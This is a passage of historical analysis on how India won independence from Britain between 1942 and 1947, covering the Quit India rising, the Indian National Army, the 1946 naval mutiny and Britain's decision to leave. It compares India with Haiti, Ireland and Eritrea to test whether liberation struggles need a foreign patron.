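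Nehru saw very little chance that Britain would agree. He also expected the movement to be short, which Berry took to mean that Nehru expected the government to jail its leaders. Berry asked why Congress would start a campaign that was bound to hinder the war. Nehru answered that hatred of the British was turning into sympathy for Japan, and that only freedom could stop this. Gandhi also tried to reassure the Americans, proposing in a letter to Roosevelt that summer that Allied troops could stay in India for the rest of the war under a treaty with a free Indian government.

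On 8 August, in Bombay, the All-India Congress Committee approved a mass non-violent campaign under the slogan "Quit India". Its supporters believed British rule would collapse if enough Indians stopped cooperating. The government detained Gandhi before he had started the campaign. In *To Lord Linlithgow* (Gandhi, 1942), he complained that he had planned to write to the viceroy before taking any action, and that the government should at least have waited until he began.

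The government had been reading Congress's mail and had informers inside the party. On 9 August it arrested Gandhi, Nehru and dozens of other leaders. It also restricted news of the campaign and allowed the provinces to take over any local council that used its funds or staff to support it, according to Papers Past's *Dramatic Development in India*. It outlawed Congress committees for a time and seized their offices. According to Robert Johnson, it eventually jailed some 66,000 people.

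News of Gandhi's arrest set off two weeks of rioting. Crowds attacked police stations, courts, post offices and revenue offices, cut telephone lines and tore up railway track. An official telegram in The National Archives' *Civil disobedience* listed riots around Dacca and Nagpur, attacks on the railways in Bihar and student strikes in Madras. It also reported that people at Benares University had declared for "Free India" and were calling the military training corps a "National Army".

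The railways worried the government most, because the lines through Bihar and the provinces to the east supplied the front against Japan. Linlithgow authorised the Royal Air Force to fly low over crowds to drive them off the tracks. The pilots had instructions to fire flares and warning shots, but Congress accused them of machine-gunning demonstrators. A mob killed the crew of one aircraft after it crash-landed. At the height of the campaign, the army had to divert a British division to Bombay.

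Linlithgow told Churchill that the rising was "by far the most serious rebellion since that of 1857", and that he had concealed its seriousness for reasons of military security. Papers Past's *Statement by India Office* shows that officials in London had told the press that the disturbances were "of a sporadic and limited character" and had not affected the countryside. That may have been an honest reading of the first incomplete reports, but Linlithgow was soon writing privately of mob violence across large areas of the countryside. His comparison with 1857 was fair as a measure of how far the unrest had spread, but it overstated the danger to British rule, because this time the army had not mutinied.

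### Why the rising failed

The loyalty of the Indian Army did more than anything else to defeat the rising. According to Robert Johnson, Congress leaders knew that violence had no chance of success while the army stayed loyal. Soldiers had joined voluntarily, and their families often depended on their pay. The rising was also weak in areas where many soldiers came from. The official telegram described the Punjab as generally quiet, apart from some wire-cutting in Lahore, and reported no incidents on the North-West Frontier. Few soldiers from those areas had to worry that troops were firing on their own relatives.

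The rebels had few weapons, and the arrests had left them without national leaders. They also lacked the support of several large groups. The Muslim League stayed out of the campaign, and most of the princes backed Britain. The Indian communists had opposed the war until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, but by 1942 they wanted Britain to win.

No foreign government aided the rising. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of China, asked Roosevelt to persuade Britain to change its policy. Roosevelt replied that anything that slowed India's war effort helped Japan, whatever the merits of the case, and offered to mediate only if both sides asked. Venkataramani and Shrivastava point out that Congress leaders could not ask from prison and that Churchill never would. *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, August 12, 1942* states that American forces in India had orders to avoid "the slightest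 participation" in India's internal politics.

The war with Japan also made Britain more determined. Officials thought they had about six weeks before a Japanese offensive and wanted to crush the revolt quickly so that 35,000 troops would be free to meet it. Existing emergency laws let them ban reports of the campaign. In Ireland, newspaper stories of burned towns had turned many British voters against the government's methods, but wartime Britain was much less sympathetic to rebels. When MPs discussed firing on saboteurs from aircraft that October, there was support for a firm line. A month later Churchill said that he had not become prime minister to "preside over the liquidation of the British Empire".

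Britain had sometimes been more flexible in peacetime. In 1930 it jailed tens of thousands of people during one of Gandhi's campaigns, then released most of them the next year under an agreement with him. But in January 1932, when it was secure and at peace, it arrested Gandhi again and suppressed the next campaign under emergency ordinances. In 1942 Britain acted faster and faced less criticism at home because of the war.

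Without Japan in the war, the rebels of August 1942 would have fared little better. They might not have risen at all, since Britain's defeats in Asia had increased Indians' anger and made British rule look temporary. If Congress had launched the same campaign in peacetime, a loyal army would probably still have contained it, though Britain might have come to terms with Gandhi sooner.

The result would have been very different if the army had mutinied. In 1857 Britain could send enough soldiers to reconquer northern India, but in 1942 it was fighting Germany, Italy and Japan and had none to spare. With the army on their side, the rebels would have benefited greatly from the Japanese threat. A rival's war gives rebels an opportunity, but they need enough force of their own to use it. Otherwise, the main effect may be to frighten the ruler into acting more harshly.

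Britain kept the Congress leaders in prison after the revolt ended. In February 1943 Gandhi began a 21-day fast after Linlithgow demanded that he repudiate the "Quit India" resolution and promise to behave well in future. Roosevelt's new representative in Delhi, William Phillips, was a lifelong admirer of Britain, but five weeks in India had shaken his faith in British fair play. Gandhi survived the fast, and Linlithgow did not release him. An American report from 1943, published by the U.S. State Department, described a "complete deadlock" that probably suited both the viceroy and Churchill.

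British officials were less confident about the future. In December 1942 army headquarters in India predicted that security was bound to deteriorate as the war neared its end, because the political parties were already preparing for a struggle over power. The war had helped Britain defeat this revolt, but it was also using up the men and money Britain would need to defeat another.

### Bose and the Indian National Army

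One Indian leader, Subhas Chandra Bose, did find a foreign patron. He had twice been president of Congress but had broken with Gandhi, partly because he was willing to use force and accept help from Britain's enemies. He escaped from house arrest in Calcutta in January 1941 and reached Berlin. The Germans let him broadcast to India and recruit a small legion from Indian prisoners of war, but Germany was too far away to do much more.

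Japan was much better placed to help. When it took Singapore in February 1942, it captured about 40,000 Indian soldiers and invited them to change sides. Thousands joined a new Indian National Army (INA) under Mohan Singh, a captured officer. He soon suspected that Japan wanted to use his men for its own purposes, and the force largely broke up that December. Bose travelled to Asia by submarine in 1943 and rebuilt it, adding Indian civilians from South-East Asia. In October he proclaimed a provisional government of free India, which Japan and its allies recognised.

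The INA had about 43,000 members at its largest. A proof of Robert Johnson's chapter has 430,000, but he corrected the extra zero in the margin. The larger figure is also hard to believe because it is about ten times the number of Indian soldiers captured at Singapore.

Japan was a patron by the definition used here, since it supplied the INA with arms and bases for much of the war and recognised Bose's provisional government. But its help came too late for the rising of August 1942, when Bose was still in Berlin and the first INA was not ready to fight. When Japan invaded north-eastern India with several thousand INA soldiers in March 1944, the rising was long over and the Congress leaders were still in prison. British and Indian troops held the towns of Imphal and Kohima, and the Japanese retreated that summer after losing tens of thousands of men, many of them to hunger and disease.

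Better timing might not have been enough. The invaders would still have had to defeat the Indian Army, which was far bigger than the INA. Many Congress leaders also distrusted Japan. Nehru told Berry that nothing would be more repugnant to him than to see India become "another Burma". If Japan had won, it might have replaced Britain as India's ruler, as Britain had hoped to replace France in Saint-Domingue.

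Congress had not asked for Japan's support, and that support did not bring it to power. Many Indian regulars who had fought the Indian National Army (INA) in Burma thought poorly of its soldiers and wanted Britain to punish them as traitors. Indian civilians were much more sympathetic to the INA, especially after the war, when Britain put some of its officers on trial.

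## India, 1945 to 1947: why Britain could no longer rule

In 1942 Britain held India because Indian soldiers, police and officials kept obeying it. By the end of 1946 the British cabinet no longer thought it could count on them and decided to leave, although Congress had not launched another Quit India campaign and the army had not mutinied.

### Ruling through the ruled

The Indian Civil Service, which ran the districts and filled the top posts in government, had about a thousand members, or one for every 400,000 people. By the end of the war, roughly half of its members were Indian. Below them, Indians did almost all the work of government, as clerks, tax collectors, magistrates and constables. Before the war there were some 60,000 British soldiers in the country, fewer than a third as many as in the Indian Army. Indian taxpayers paid most of the cost of both forces.

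In his 1909 pamphlet *Hind Swaraj* ("Indian Home Rule"), Gandhi argued that Indians had given India to the English, who had not taken it by strength, and that Indians kept them there by working with them. He concluded that if enough Indians refused to serve the government, pay its taxes or use its courts, British rule would end without anyone having to defeat the British army.

Gandhi was right that Britain could not have replaced its Indian staff, but people find it hard to stop cooperating all at once. A constable who resigned alone lost his pay and pension, and another man took his job. He had much more reason to disobey if he expected his colleagues to do the same or the government to fall soon. Such obedience can last for decades and then end quickly. In 1942 most Indian soldiers and policemen could still expect Britain to be paying them the following year, but by 1946 they expected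 to be working for Congress or the Muslim League before long.

### The trials of the INA officers

In December 1945 army headquarters in India drew up a secret plan for dealing with political violence. Robert Johnson reports that the whole plan depended on the loyalty of Indian troops, which its planners could not take for granted. Britain was then prosecuting officers of the Indian National Army (INA), whom much of the Indian public regarded as heroes.

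The first INA trial opened in November 1945 at the Red Fort in Delhi. The three defendants were a Hindu, a Muslim and a Sikh, which made it easy for rival parties to defend them together. Nehru, who had given up legal practice decades earlier, joined the defence team. Sir Francis Tuker, a corps commander, suggested deporting INA men to Japan or using "the wall and the firing squad". Indian politicians feared a reign of terror.

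The court sentenced the three officers to transportation for life, but Field Marshal Claude Auchinleck, the commander-in-chief, cancelled the sentence in January 1946. Protests continued over other cases, and crowds rioted in Calcutta in February. According to Meyer's *The Royal Indian Navy Mutiny of 1946*, the viceroy, Lord Wavell, wanted to "stick it out" but thought Auchinleck was hoping for permission to abandon the trials.

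The dispute was still going on a year later, when Lord Mountbatten replaced Wavell. Mountbatten (1968) recalled in *Reflections on the Transfer of Power and Jawaharlal Nehru* that every party in the Indian assembly supported a motion to free the remaining INA prisoners. Auchinleck said that he would lose the army's confidence if the viceroy overruled him, and he would probably have resigned. The viceroy now needed a Congress leader's help to keep his own commander-in-chief, and Nehru gave it by persuading his colleagues to accept a review by India's Federal Court.

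### The naval mutiny

The Royal Indian Navy had grown very quickly during the war and was short of experienced officers. Its sailors had worse pay and food than British sailors, and many were about to lose their jobs. At the *Talwar*, a shore-based signals school in Bombay, a wireless operator named B. C. Dutt and about twenty friends began painting nationalist slogans on the walls. In February 1946, officers caught Dutt with glue on his hands. A few days later the school's commander, F. W. King, called his men "sons of coolies" and worse.

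The men at the *Talwar* began a hunger strike on 18 February, and the strike soon spread to other bases and ships, where sailors hauled down the British flag. Meyer estimates that about 20,000 men took part but notes that some estimates are below 15,000. Libero, in *Mr King's Bad Language*, counts more than 20,000 sailors, 78 ships and 20 shore stations. The lowest figures are just over 10,000 men and 66 ships and shore stations.

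The strikers demanded the release of political prisoners, including the INA men, and the withdrawal of Indian troops from Indonesia, where they were helping to restore Dutch rule. Their other demands were about pay, food, demobilisation and how officers treated them. Meyer concludes that most of them cared more about these grievances than about independence.

The army sent an Indian battalion to confine the sailors to barracks, and on 21 February the soldiers and sailors fired on each other. Admiral John Godfrey, who commanded the navy, suggested that he would rather destroy it than let it fall into chaos. The sailors had expected nationalist leaders to support them. But Vallabhbhai Patel, one of the most powerful men in Congress, told them to surrender, and Jinnah offered help only if they kept to lawful methods. They surrendered within a week of starting.

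Few sailors or soldiers died. Most of the dead were civilians in Bombay, where the Communist Party had called a general strike and troops used machine guns on the crowds. An intelligence report written the next day put the toll at 63 dead and 777 injured. That was probably too low, since some of the wounded must have died later. The Communist leader Shripad Dange accused the British of shooting 250 civilians.

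The timing suggests that the mutiny did not cause Britain's decision to leave, although some historians have treated it as the point at which British rule became impossible. On 19 February, when the mutiny was a day old, the British government announced that three cabinet ministers would travel to India to negotiate independence. Wavell did not panic. He played eighteen holes of golf during the mutiny and told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that it did not show "any inherent rottenness" in the navy.

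The mutiny also gave Britain some reason for confidence, because Indian soldiers had obeyed orders to fire on Indian sailors. But they did so while Congress was calling for calm. Patel and his colleagues expected to inherit the armed forces and did not want them to learn to disobey. Nobody knows how the army would have behaved if Congress had called on it to join. British forces were restless too, and in January British airmen in India had gone on strike because they wanted to go home.

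### A government running on prestige

The three ministers, including Stafford Cripps, spent the spring of 1946 trying to get Congress and the Muslim League to agree on a constitution. They proposed a loose union in which groups of provinces would run most of their own affairs, but the parties could not agree on what the proposal meant. In August the League called a day of "direct action" for a separate Muslim state, and Hindus and Muslims fought in the streets of Calcutta. Wavell counted 4,400 dead and 16,000 injured.

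In September Wavell formed an interim government under Nehru, which the League joined the following month. He also wrote a secret paper warning that the machinery of British control was "rapidly running down". The civil service had always been small, he wrote, and had relied on its prestige and on a certainty of government support that it no longer had. The war had brought many poorly trained men into the police, and religious loyalties were strong among them. Officials at every level knew that the British would soon leave and that they "must look for the prospects to new masters". If an Indian provincial government threatened to resign, the British governor had nobody to put in its place. He could enforce his decisions only "by persuasion and bluff", which did not always work. Wavell thought Britain could go on like this for eighteen months at most.

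Britain's own promises had helped to weaken its rule. In 1942 Cripps had offered India independence after the war. In March 1946 Attlee said his ministers would help India "attain her freedom as speedily and fully as possible", as recorded in *British Government Statement* (1946) in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook. An ambitious policeman then had less reason to arrest a Congress politician who might soon be his minister. Each promise made India harder to govern in the meantime, which gave Britain a reason to leave sooner.

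Wavell wrote of the administration outside the army that "we are simply running on the momentum of our previous prestige". The army was the exception. On the last day of 1946 he wrote in his journal that it seemed unaffected so far, though he doubted that this could last. By 1946 it had also shrunk to 800,000 men, well under half its wartime peak, and the government planned to cut it to 340,000 by the middle of 1947. Auchinleck thought it was already too small to keep order.

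### Wavell's Breakdown Plan

Wavell had been working on a fallback plan since 1945 in case the Indian parties could not agree. Chawla, in *Wavell's Breakdown Plan, 1945-47*, shows that it began as a way to pressure Jinnah. If the League insisted on Pakistan, its proposed Muslim state, Britain would divide the large provinces of Punjab and Bengal and give Pakistan only their mainly Muslim districts. Wavell hoped Jinnah would then prefer a united India.

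By the autumn of 1946 the Breakdown Plan had become a plan for leaving India. Britain would first hand over Bombay, Madras, Orissa and the Central Provinces, which had Hindu majorities, and withdraw its troops and officials from them. It would hold the north for a while, then leave the whole country by 31 March 1948. Two of the provinces Wavell meant to hold, Bihar and the United Provinces, also had Hindu majorities. He included them so that Britain would not appear to be protecting only the Muslims.

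Wavell knew the plan was dangerous. The army might have to divide, it could run into fighting as it retreated to the north, and millions of Hindus and Sikhs lived in the mainly Muslim provinces. He later described the scheme to Mountbatten as "Operation Madhouse".

Wavell told ministers that the only alternative to his Breakdown Plan was to rule India by force for at least another fifteen years. Lord Listowel, who had sat on the cabinet's India Committee, described their response in *The British Partner in the Transfer of Power* (1980). The committee learned that ruling by force would take four or five more divisions of British troops, and it quickly rejected the idea because the British people were tired of war. It didn't like the Breakdown Plan either. Ministers feared that the plan would destroy any remaining chance of an agreement, and Attlee pointed out that it would need new legislation.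 In January 1947 they put it aside, to use only if negotiations failed completely.

Four or five divisions meant perhaps 70,000 to 90,000 men. Britain had released more than four million people from its forces since the war, but it still had conscription and was keeping about 100,000 soldiers in Palestine. It could therefore have found the men for India if ministers had been willing to accept the political consequences. But it could not have governed with those men alone, because they would have needed Indian officials to tell them whom to arrest and Indian troops to hold the places they could not reach. On 10 December 1946 the cabinet concluded that it could not "put back the clock" to firm British rule, because neither the army nor the administration in India was capable of it.

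### A debt to India and a loan from America

Britain had also run out of money. In 1939 it had agreed to pay most of the cost of Indian troops who fought outside India, and it bought large quantities of Indian supplies during the war. It could not spare the goods to send in return, so it credited India with pounds in London, known as sterling balances, which India could not freely spend.

Hussain (2025), in *Decolonisation, Unstable Sovereignties and Development*, puts Britain's total sterling debts at £517 million in 1939 and £3,567 million at the end of 1945. About £1,300 million of the later figure was owed to India. The chancellor of the exchequer, Hugh Dalton, told Parliament that the debt to India had risen by about £7 million a week in the last months of 1945 and was still rising by £2 million a week early in 1946 (Hansard, *Reserve Bank of India (Sterling Balances)*). Abreu (2016),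 in *Britain as a debtor*, finds that Britain's total sterling debts equalled 60 per cent of the aid it had received from the United States under Lend-Lease, the main American wartime aid programme.

India had owed money to British investors for generations, but during the Second World War it bought back most of that debt and became Britain's largest creditor. Quartz's *How Winston Churchill stole from India for Britain's war* cites the historian Dietmar Rothermund's view that this made it easier for Britain to let India go.

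The debt gave Indians surprisingly little power over Britain, however, because Britain kept the money in its own bank and could refuse to hand it over. In February 1947 British negotiators in Delhi offered to release £150 million over four years. The Indians wanted at least £100 million a year, and the talks collapsed. The temporary agreement India signed on 14 August, the day before independence, left most of the money frozen. Attlee had also told the ministers he sent to India in 1946 not to offer financial concessions in return for a political settlement. Some British politicians even thought the debt was a reason to stay. Churchill had asked whether Britain was to borrow hundreds of millions to defend India only "to be kicked out" by the Indians afterwards.

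Britain's poverty mattered more because it made fifteen years of occupation hard to afford. The historian B. R. Tomlinson, whom Hussain cites, considers Britain's dire finances a precondition for the transfer of power.

Britain borrowed from the United States to get through the first years of peace. The two governments signed an agreement on 6 December 1945 for a loan of $3.75 billion, repayable over fifty years. Britain did not finish paying until December 2006, according to *What's the context?* (2020), a British government history blog. The loan was smaller than Britain's debt to India, which Abreu puts at $5.28 billion.

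There is no good evidence that the United States used the loan to force Britain out of India, although the loan gave it an obvious means of doing so. The conditions concerned trade and currency. Within a year of the loan taking effect in July 1946, Britain had to let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned from current trade for dollars. It also had to reach settlements with the countries to which it owed sterling. An American *Summary of Economic and Financial Agreements* presented the loan as a way of bringing Britain into a new system of world trade. President Truman gave the same reason in a statement when the US Congress approved it (Truman Library, 1946). In January 1947 the US treasury secretary, John Snyder, complained to Dalton that the terms on which Britain was settling its debts might break the agreement, but he did not ask Britain to leave India.

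When American diplomats intervened in Indian politics, they pressed Congress to accept Britain's plan. In early December 1946 the British embassy in Washington suggested that the Americans speak to Nehru. Acheson (1946), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chargé in India (Merrell)*, passed on the request and told the American mission in Delhi to see Nehru before the Congress leadership met. Four days later Acheson instructed the same diplomats to tell Nehru that the United States was acting "solely on US initiative" and was "politically disinterested". Nehru would have had some reason to doubt this. Acheson wanted Congress to accept a weak central government at first, and pointed out that America's own had gained power over time.

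John Darwin, a historian of the end of the British Empire, argues that the final settlement in India satisfied American demands and so protected American financial support for Britain. British ministers may well have seen that as an advantage. But Listowel recalled that the India Committee had set out to give India independence from its first meeting in August 1945, almost four months before Britain signed the American loan agreement. The loan also made staying in India slightly easier, because it gave Britain more money to spend.

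### The decision to leave

On 20 February 1947 Attlee announced that Britain would hand over power by June 1948. He had chosen Mountbatten as the new viceroy, and Mountbatten had asked for a fixed date to convince Indians that Britain meant to leave. Listowel credits Wavell with suggesting the idea first.

Dalton wrote four days later that when a country was not wanted, and lacked the force and perhaps the will to crush those who did not want it, "the only thing to do is to come out". He doubted that one person in a hundred thousand in Britain cared, so long as nobody was attacking British people in India. Lord Ismay, Mountbatten's chief of staff, had thought before leaving England that June 1948 might be too soon. After a week in India he decided it was too late. The few remaining British officials were exhausted, and British troops were little more than "token forces". He feared that Britain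 would soon have enormous responsibilities and no power to carry them out.

Mountbatten could not get Congress and the League to agree on a united country. In June he announced that Britain would divide India and leave in August, ten months early. India and Pakistan became independent dominions in mid-August, and Britain published the new borders two days later.

Hindus and Sikhs fled Pakistan and Muslims fled India, while armed gangs attacked them on the roads and in trains. Johnson says most scholars put the number killed at about half a million, though other estimates range from 200,000 to two million. About five million people crossed the new borders in each direction. In the Punjab, where Britain had recruited many of its soldiers, some of the killers were veterans of the Indian Army. General Sir Frank Messervy advised warning former soldiers that they would lose their pensions if they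 took part. Many policemen joined the attacks, so the army had little information about where to expect the next one.

British officials disagreed about whether a slower departure would have saved lives. Sir George Cunningham, governor of the North-West Frontier Province, thought the speed had made the violence far worse. Mountbatten's defenders reply that Britain was losing the means to keep order each month it stayed. More time might have let the army finish dividing itself and move more troops to the Punjab, but it would not have restored the police, who had stopped being reliable before Mountbatten arrived.

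### Indian pressure and British priorities

Historians have explained Britain's departure in two main ways. Judith Brown emphasised the growing strength of the Indian nationalist movement. Darwin emphasised changes in Britain, where voters wanted houses, jobs and a welfare state, the government needed to stabilise the economy, and India had become less important to trade. Johnson argues that these accounts complement each other, and that Britain left because of both unrest in India and new priorities at home.

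Britain's other colonies suggest that its priorities do not fully explain why it left India. Despite the same debts and voters, it kept most of its African colonies for another ten or fifteen years and hoped to make money from them. Nationalist movements there were much weaker than Congress in 1945. If India had been as quiet, Attlee's government would probably have moved towards self-government more slowly.

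Indian pressure may have been enough on its own to end British rule. France and the Netherlands suffered more than Britain in the war, and Germany occupied both, yet they fought to recover their Asian colonies, the Dutch in Indonesia until 1949 and the French in Indochina until 1954. A determined British government could have tried the same in India, and Churchill might have done so if he had won the 1945 election.

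He would probably have failed. India had about five times as many people as Indonesia, and Britain could not have fought Congress there without using Indian troops. Some regiments might have obeyed for a year or two, especially if the Muslim League had taken Britain's side. But the army would have been fighting the politicians most Hindus had just voted for, and its officers knew that Britain had already promised to leave. So Johnson is right that both explanations are needed for a negotiated departure in 1947. Indian resistance alone would probably still have ended British rule, but later and after a war.

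### Without the Second World War

Britain had begun to share power in India long before the Second World War. In 1917 it announced that it aimed to introduce self-government in stages. An act of 1919 let elected Indian ministers run matters such as education and health in the provinces, while British governors kept control of the police and most of the money. The act of 1935 extended self-government in the provinces. It also proposed an Indian federation, which could not start until enough princes joined, and they refused. Even under the federation, the viceroy would have kept control of defence and foreign policy.

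Listowel presented independence as the last stage of this process. That was a flattering account from a minister who had helped to complete the process, but he admitted that Indian pressure increasingly set the pace. He also thought Conservative governments had wasted a chance between the wars, when Gandhi was asking only for dominion status and most Muslims had not yet taken up the idea of Pakistan. Many Indian nationalists believed the reforms were meant to delay independence, and some Conservatives certainly wanted to prevent it. Whittington (2015), in *An Imperialist at Bay*, describes the diehards around Churchill as men who wanted to keep India whatever the consequences.

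Without the Second World War, Britain would probably still have been ruling India in 1947. It would not have owed India a huge debt or had an Indian National Army to put on trial. The Conservatives had a large majority in 1939 and might well have won the next election. The Government of India Act 1935 set no date for dominion status, and the dispute with the princes could have lasted for years. The war interrupted the reforms, but the planned federation was already in trouble.

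British rule depended more on Indians every year. Even without the war, half the civil service would soon have been Indian, and the army had begun training Indian officers. Congress was learning to govern in the provinces. To reverse this, Britain would have had to dismiss elected governments and send out thousands of its own people to do work that Indians were already doing, and few British voters would have wanted to pay for that. General Reginald Savory, a senior officer of the Indian Army, wrote in June 1947 that ten more years would have let Britain hand over "a running show". That was only his guess, but India would probably have become a dominion in the 1950s, perhaps without partition.

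## What took the place of a patron in the three cases

No single factor took the place of a patron in all three countries. The table grades seven factors for Haiti (1791–1804), Ireland (1916–1921) and India (1942–1947). A factor counts as decisive if the revolt would probably have failed, or won far less, without it. It counts as contributing if it only made success quicker or more complete, and absent if it did nothing noticeable for the rebels.

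| Factor | Haiti | Ireland | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained state sponsorship | Contributing: Spain armed rebels in the 1790s, but no state sponsored them for long after 1801 | Absent: German help failed in 1916, and no state helped after that | Absent: Japan sponsored the Indian National Army, not Congress |
| A rival's war during the struggle | Decisive: France was short of soldiers, so it freed and armed slaves | Contributing: the conscription crisis of 1918 won votes for Sinn Féin | Contributing: it helped produce a promise of independence, though it also made Britain harsher in 1942 |
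| Exhaustion from an earlier war | Absent: France could still send a huge army in 1802 | Contributing: Britain had a small army and large debts | Contributing: Britain could hardly afford a long occupation |
| Disease | Decisive: yellow fever destroyed Leclerc's army | Absent: no epidemic affected the outcome | Absent: it played no part in Britain's decision |
| Diaspora money | Absent: the rebels had no body of donors abroad | Contributing: Americans paid for most of the Dáil's government | Absent: Congress did not depend on donors abroad |
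| Foreign and domestic opinion | Contributing: French hostility to slavery helped bring about abolition in 1794 | Decisive: British voters would not accept the methods needed to win | Contributing: British voters were tired of war |
| The ruler's dependence on the ruled | Contributing: Leclerc relied on black troops, who deserted him | Contributing: policemen resigned and councils backed the Dáil | Decisive: Britain could not replace its Indian officials, police and soldiers |

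Several of these grades are open to argument. In Haiti, the war of the 1790s was decisive, but the war of 1803 probably was not. Each world war appears in two rows, one for the fighting and one for the debts and small armies it left behind, so those rows are not independent. The table leaves out the rebels' own strength because all three revolts needed it to succeed.

A rival's war, public opinion and the ruler's dependence on the ruled appear in Haiti, Ireland and India alike, but three cases are too few to show that a revolt needs them. The decisive factors also differ from one country to the next, which suggests that several things can take a patron's place.

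### Did they need a patron?

Ireland is the clearest evidence against the strong claim that a revolt cannot succeed without a patron. Irish rebels had patrons in 1798 and 1916 and lost both times, then won in 1921 without one. The claim would survive if American donors counted as a patron, but it would no longer be about states, and almost any people with prosperous emigrants would count as having a patron.

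India also counts against the strong version of the claim that liberation struggles need a foreign patron. Japan backed the Indian National Army, which lost. The later trials of that army's officers embarrassed Britain, so Japan accidentally gave Congress some help, but Britain would have been losing control of its Indian staff even without the trials.

Haiti is a weaker counterexample because Spain armed the rebels and the American navy fought one of Louverture's opponents, although neither was helping by 1802. Some of the soldiers who beat the French had learned to fight in Spanish service, which could support the strong version of the claim that liberation struggles need a foreign patron. But Louverture's men spent much longer fighting for France, which would probably have armed them even if Spain had not.

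The strong version is therefore false as a rule about every revolt, though it may be true of most. *Beating Goliath* (Record, 2007) again ranked outside help first after reviewing eleven insurgent wars since 1775, but the book is mainly about victories. A reviewer in *Small Wars Journal* also wished Record had considered diasporas, and the Irish case suggests this is a serious gap.

Foreign help may need to be steady to do much good. RAND gives the example of Angola, where a movement with consistent foreign backing eclipsed a competitor that had help from more than a dozen countries but dedicated support from none. Haiti's rebels were in much the same position as the competitor. Spain, the United States and Britain each helped them for a while, for reasons of their own, and then stopped or changed sides. This list of governments probably makes Haiti's foreign support look more valuable than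 it was.

### Did the ruler need rivals?

No case in the table contradicts the weak version of the claim, that a revolt can succeed only if the ruler has rivals. France had a powerful enemy throughout the revolt in Haiti, and Britain had recently fought a world war both when it gave up most of Ireland and when it left India.

The main objection is that every empire has had rivals. Rome had Parthia, and Han China had the nomads on its northern frontier. Every revolt has therefore been against a ruler with rivals, so none could have provided a counterexample.

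Suppose historians list fifty successful revolts and find that the ruler had rivals in all fifty. They would find this whether rivals are necessary for success or make no difference, because every ruler they could have studied had rivals. The evidence has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so by Bayes's rule it gives no reason to favor one over the other, and the same would be true of a list of five hundred revolts.

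*Realists and Idealists in QCA*, an article about a method for comparing cases, warns that a condition can pass a test of necessity and still be trivial. Oxygen, for example, would pass for every revolution. One can check whether failed revolts lacked patrons, but the same check doesn't help with rulers' rivals, because the rulers who crushed revolts had rivals too.

Historians have reasons to think rivals mattered even if they can't find an empire without rivals for comparison. A rival can draw away troops or make the ruler desperate for recruits, and the people involved often wrote down what they were doing and why. For example, the French commissioners' offer of freedom in June 1793 named Spain as an enemy that the freed men would have to fight, which shows how the war with Spain led to the offer.

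The argument that rival powers took the place of a patron supports the weak version of the claim much more strongly in Haiti than in Ireland or India. In 1921 other subject peoples were tying down most of the soldiers Britain could not spare for Ireland, and in 1946 the British cabinet was worried about its control over Indian soldiers and officials. Rival powers had mattered earlier, in the wars that left Britain short of men and money.

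The timing is also a problem for the weak version. If a rival's pressure mattered most, Irish rebels should have done best in 1798 or 1916, and Indian rebels in 1942. They lost in those years and won in peacetime. A defender can answer that wars weaken empires slowly, which is plausible for both world wars. But the defender then has to limit how long the delay can be. Most empires have fought a serious war within living memory, so without a limit the claim would fit almost any case.

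Ministers rarely write down what they take for granted, which makes it harder to trace causes through documents. The cabinet of 1921 had no reason to record how far decades of competition with other powers had shaped Britain's taxes, army and politics, so a historian relying on its papers may underestimate the effect of those rivals. Documents also cannot rule out that something else would have had the same effect. The commissioners of 1793 were fighting white French rebels as well as Spain, and a large enough civil war alone might have led them to make the same offer.

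The weaker claim, that a liberation struggle needs its ruler to have a foreign enemy, is unproven, and the evidence leans somewhat against it as an absolute rule. A rival's war was decisive in Haiti. British voters' disgust mattered more in Ireland, as did the loss of Indians' obedience in India. Neither required a foreign enemy, although earlier wars brought independence forward by some years. All these rulers had rivals, so applying the evidence to a ruler without any is extrapolation.

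### Openings and the people who used them

Many people who value these revolts would object to this inquiry, because attributing Leclerc's defeat to yellow fever and Lloyd George's to British voters can make the rebels look like lucky bystanders. Such explanations also warrant suspicion because defeated officers like them, since losing to disease or to politicians at home is less embarrassing than losing to an army of former slaves.

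The fever and the European war gave the slaves of Saint-Domingue a chance to win, but other people had similar chances and lost. Guadeloupe had much the same climate and the same French government, yet France restored slavery there in 1802. In India, Japan's advance gave Congress an opening in 1942, but the rising failed because the Indian Army stayed loyal. The rebels in Saint-Domingue can therefore be credited with using their chance, even though the fever and the war created it.

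Rebels also made some of the openings themselves. Yellow fever and the wars of the 1790s would have occurred even if the rebels had stayed at home, but the British public would have had no reprisals to read about and be disgusted by. Indian policemen would have had much less reason to doubt Britain's future if Congress had not looked likely to replace it. Black armies even made the fever more damaging by keeping the British in the ports where it was worst. The objection is therefore fair, in that not everything in the table was luck.

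### Eritrea and the claim of self-reliance

Eritrea, on the Red Sea coast north of Ethiopia, is a good test of these conclusions because many who fought for its independence believe they won alone. Italy ruled it until British forces took it in 1941, and the United Nations federated it with Ethiopia in 1952. In September 1961 a small group of Eritreans attacked a police post, starting a war that lasted until 1991. Emperor Haile Selassie annexed Eritrea in 1962. The United States armed Ethiopia for the first half of the war, and the Soviet Union armed it for most of the second.

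MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, reports that the Eritreans depended mainly on captured weapons and contributions from a well-organised diaspora. *Secession and Separatist Conflicts in Postcolonial Africa* also mainly emphasises the Eritreans' own efforts, including a patient guerrilla strategy modelled on Mao Zedong's and social reforms that won over the population. In *African Diplomacy of Liberation*, Weldemichael argues that the movement would probably have failed without foreign help, but credits Eritrean diplomats with obtaining it.

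The early Eritrean revolt had patrons. Exiles in Cairo founded the Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF) in 1960. According to Horn Review (2026), Egypt began paying for military training that year, and several Arab states pledged support in 1962. Weldemichael describes Egypt's help as lukewarm, because Egypt needed Ethiopia's goodwill over the waters of the Nile. Syria did much more: it trained and armed Eritreans from 1963, and in 1965 it allowed the ELF to equip its fighters with AK-47 rifles, a decade before the Soviet Union did the same for the Ethiopian army. Iraq started helping a year later, partly to outdo Syria. Somalia, which claimed part of Ethiopia, gave Eritrean activists passports.

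The ELF received most of this early help but did not win the war. It came to depend on Syria and Iraq, which backed competing factions within it. One of its leaders later admitted that it had not collected money from Eritreans abroad because its friends in the region were paying. Young radicals broke away and by 1973 had formed the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF), which raised large sums from Eritreans in Europe and North America. The EPLF drove the last ELF fighters into Sudan in the early 1980s. It had some Arab help too, but nobody has disclosed how much, so it's hard to say how self-reliant it was.

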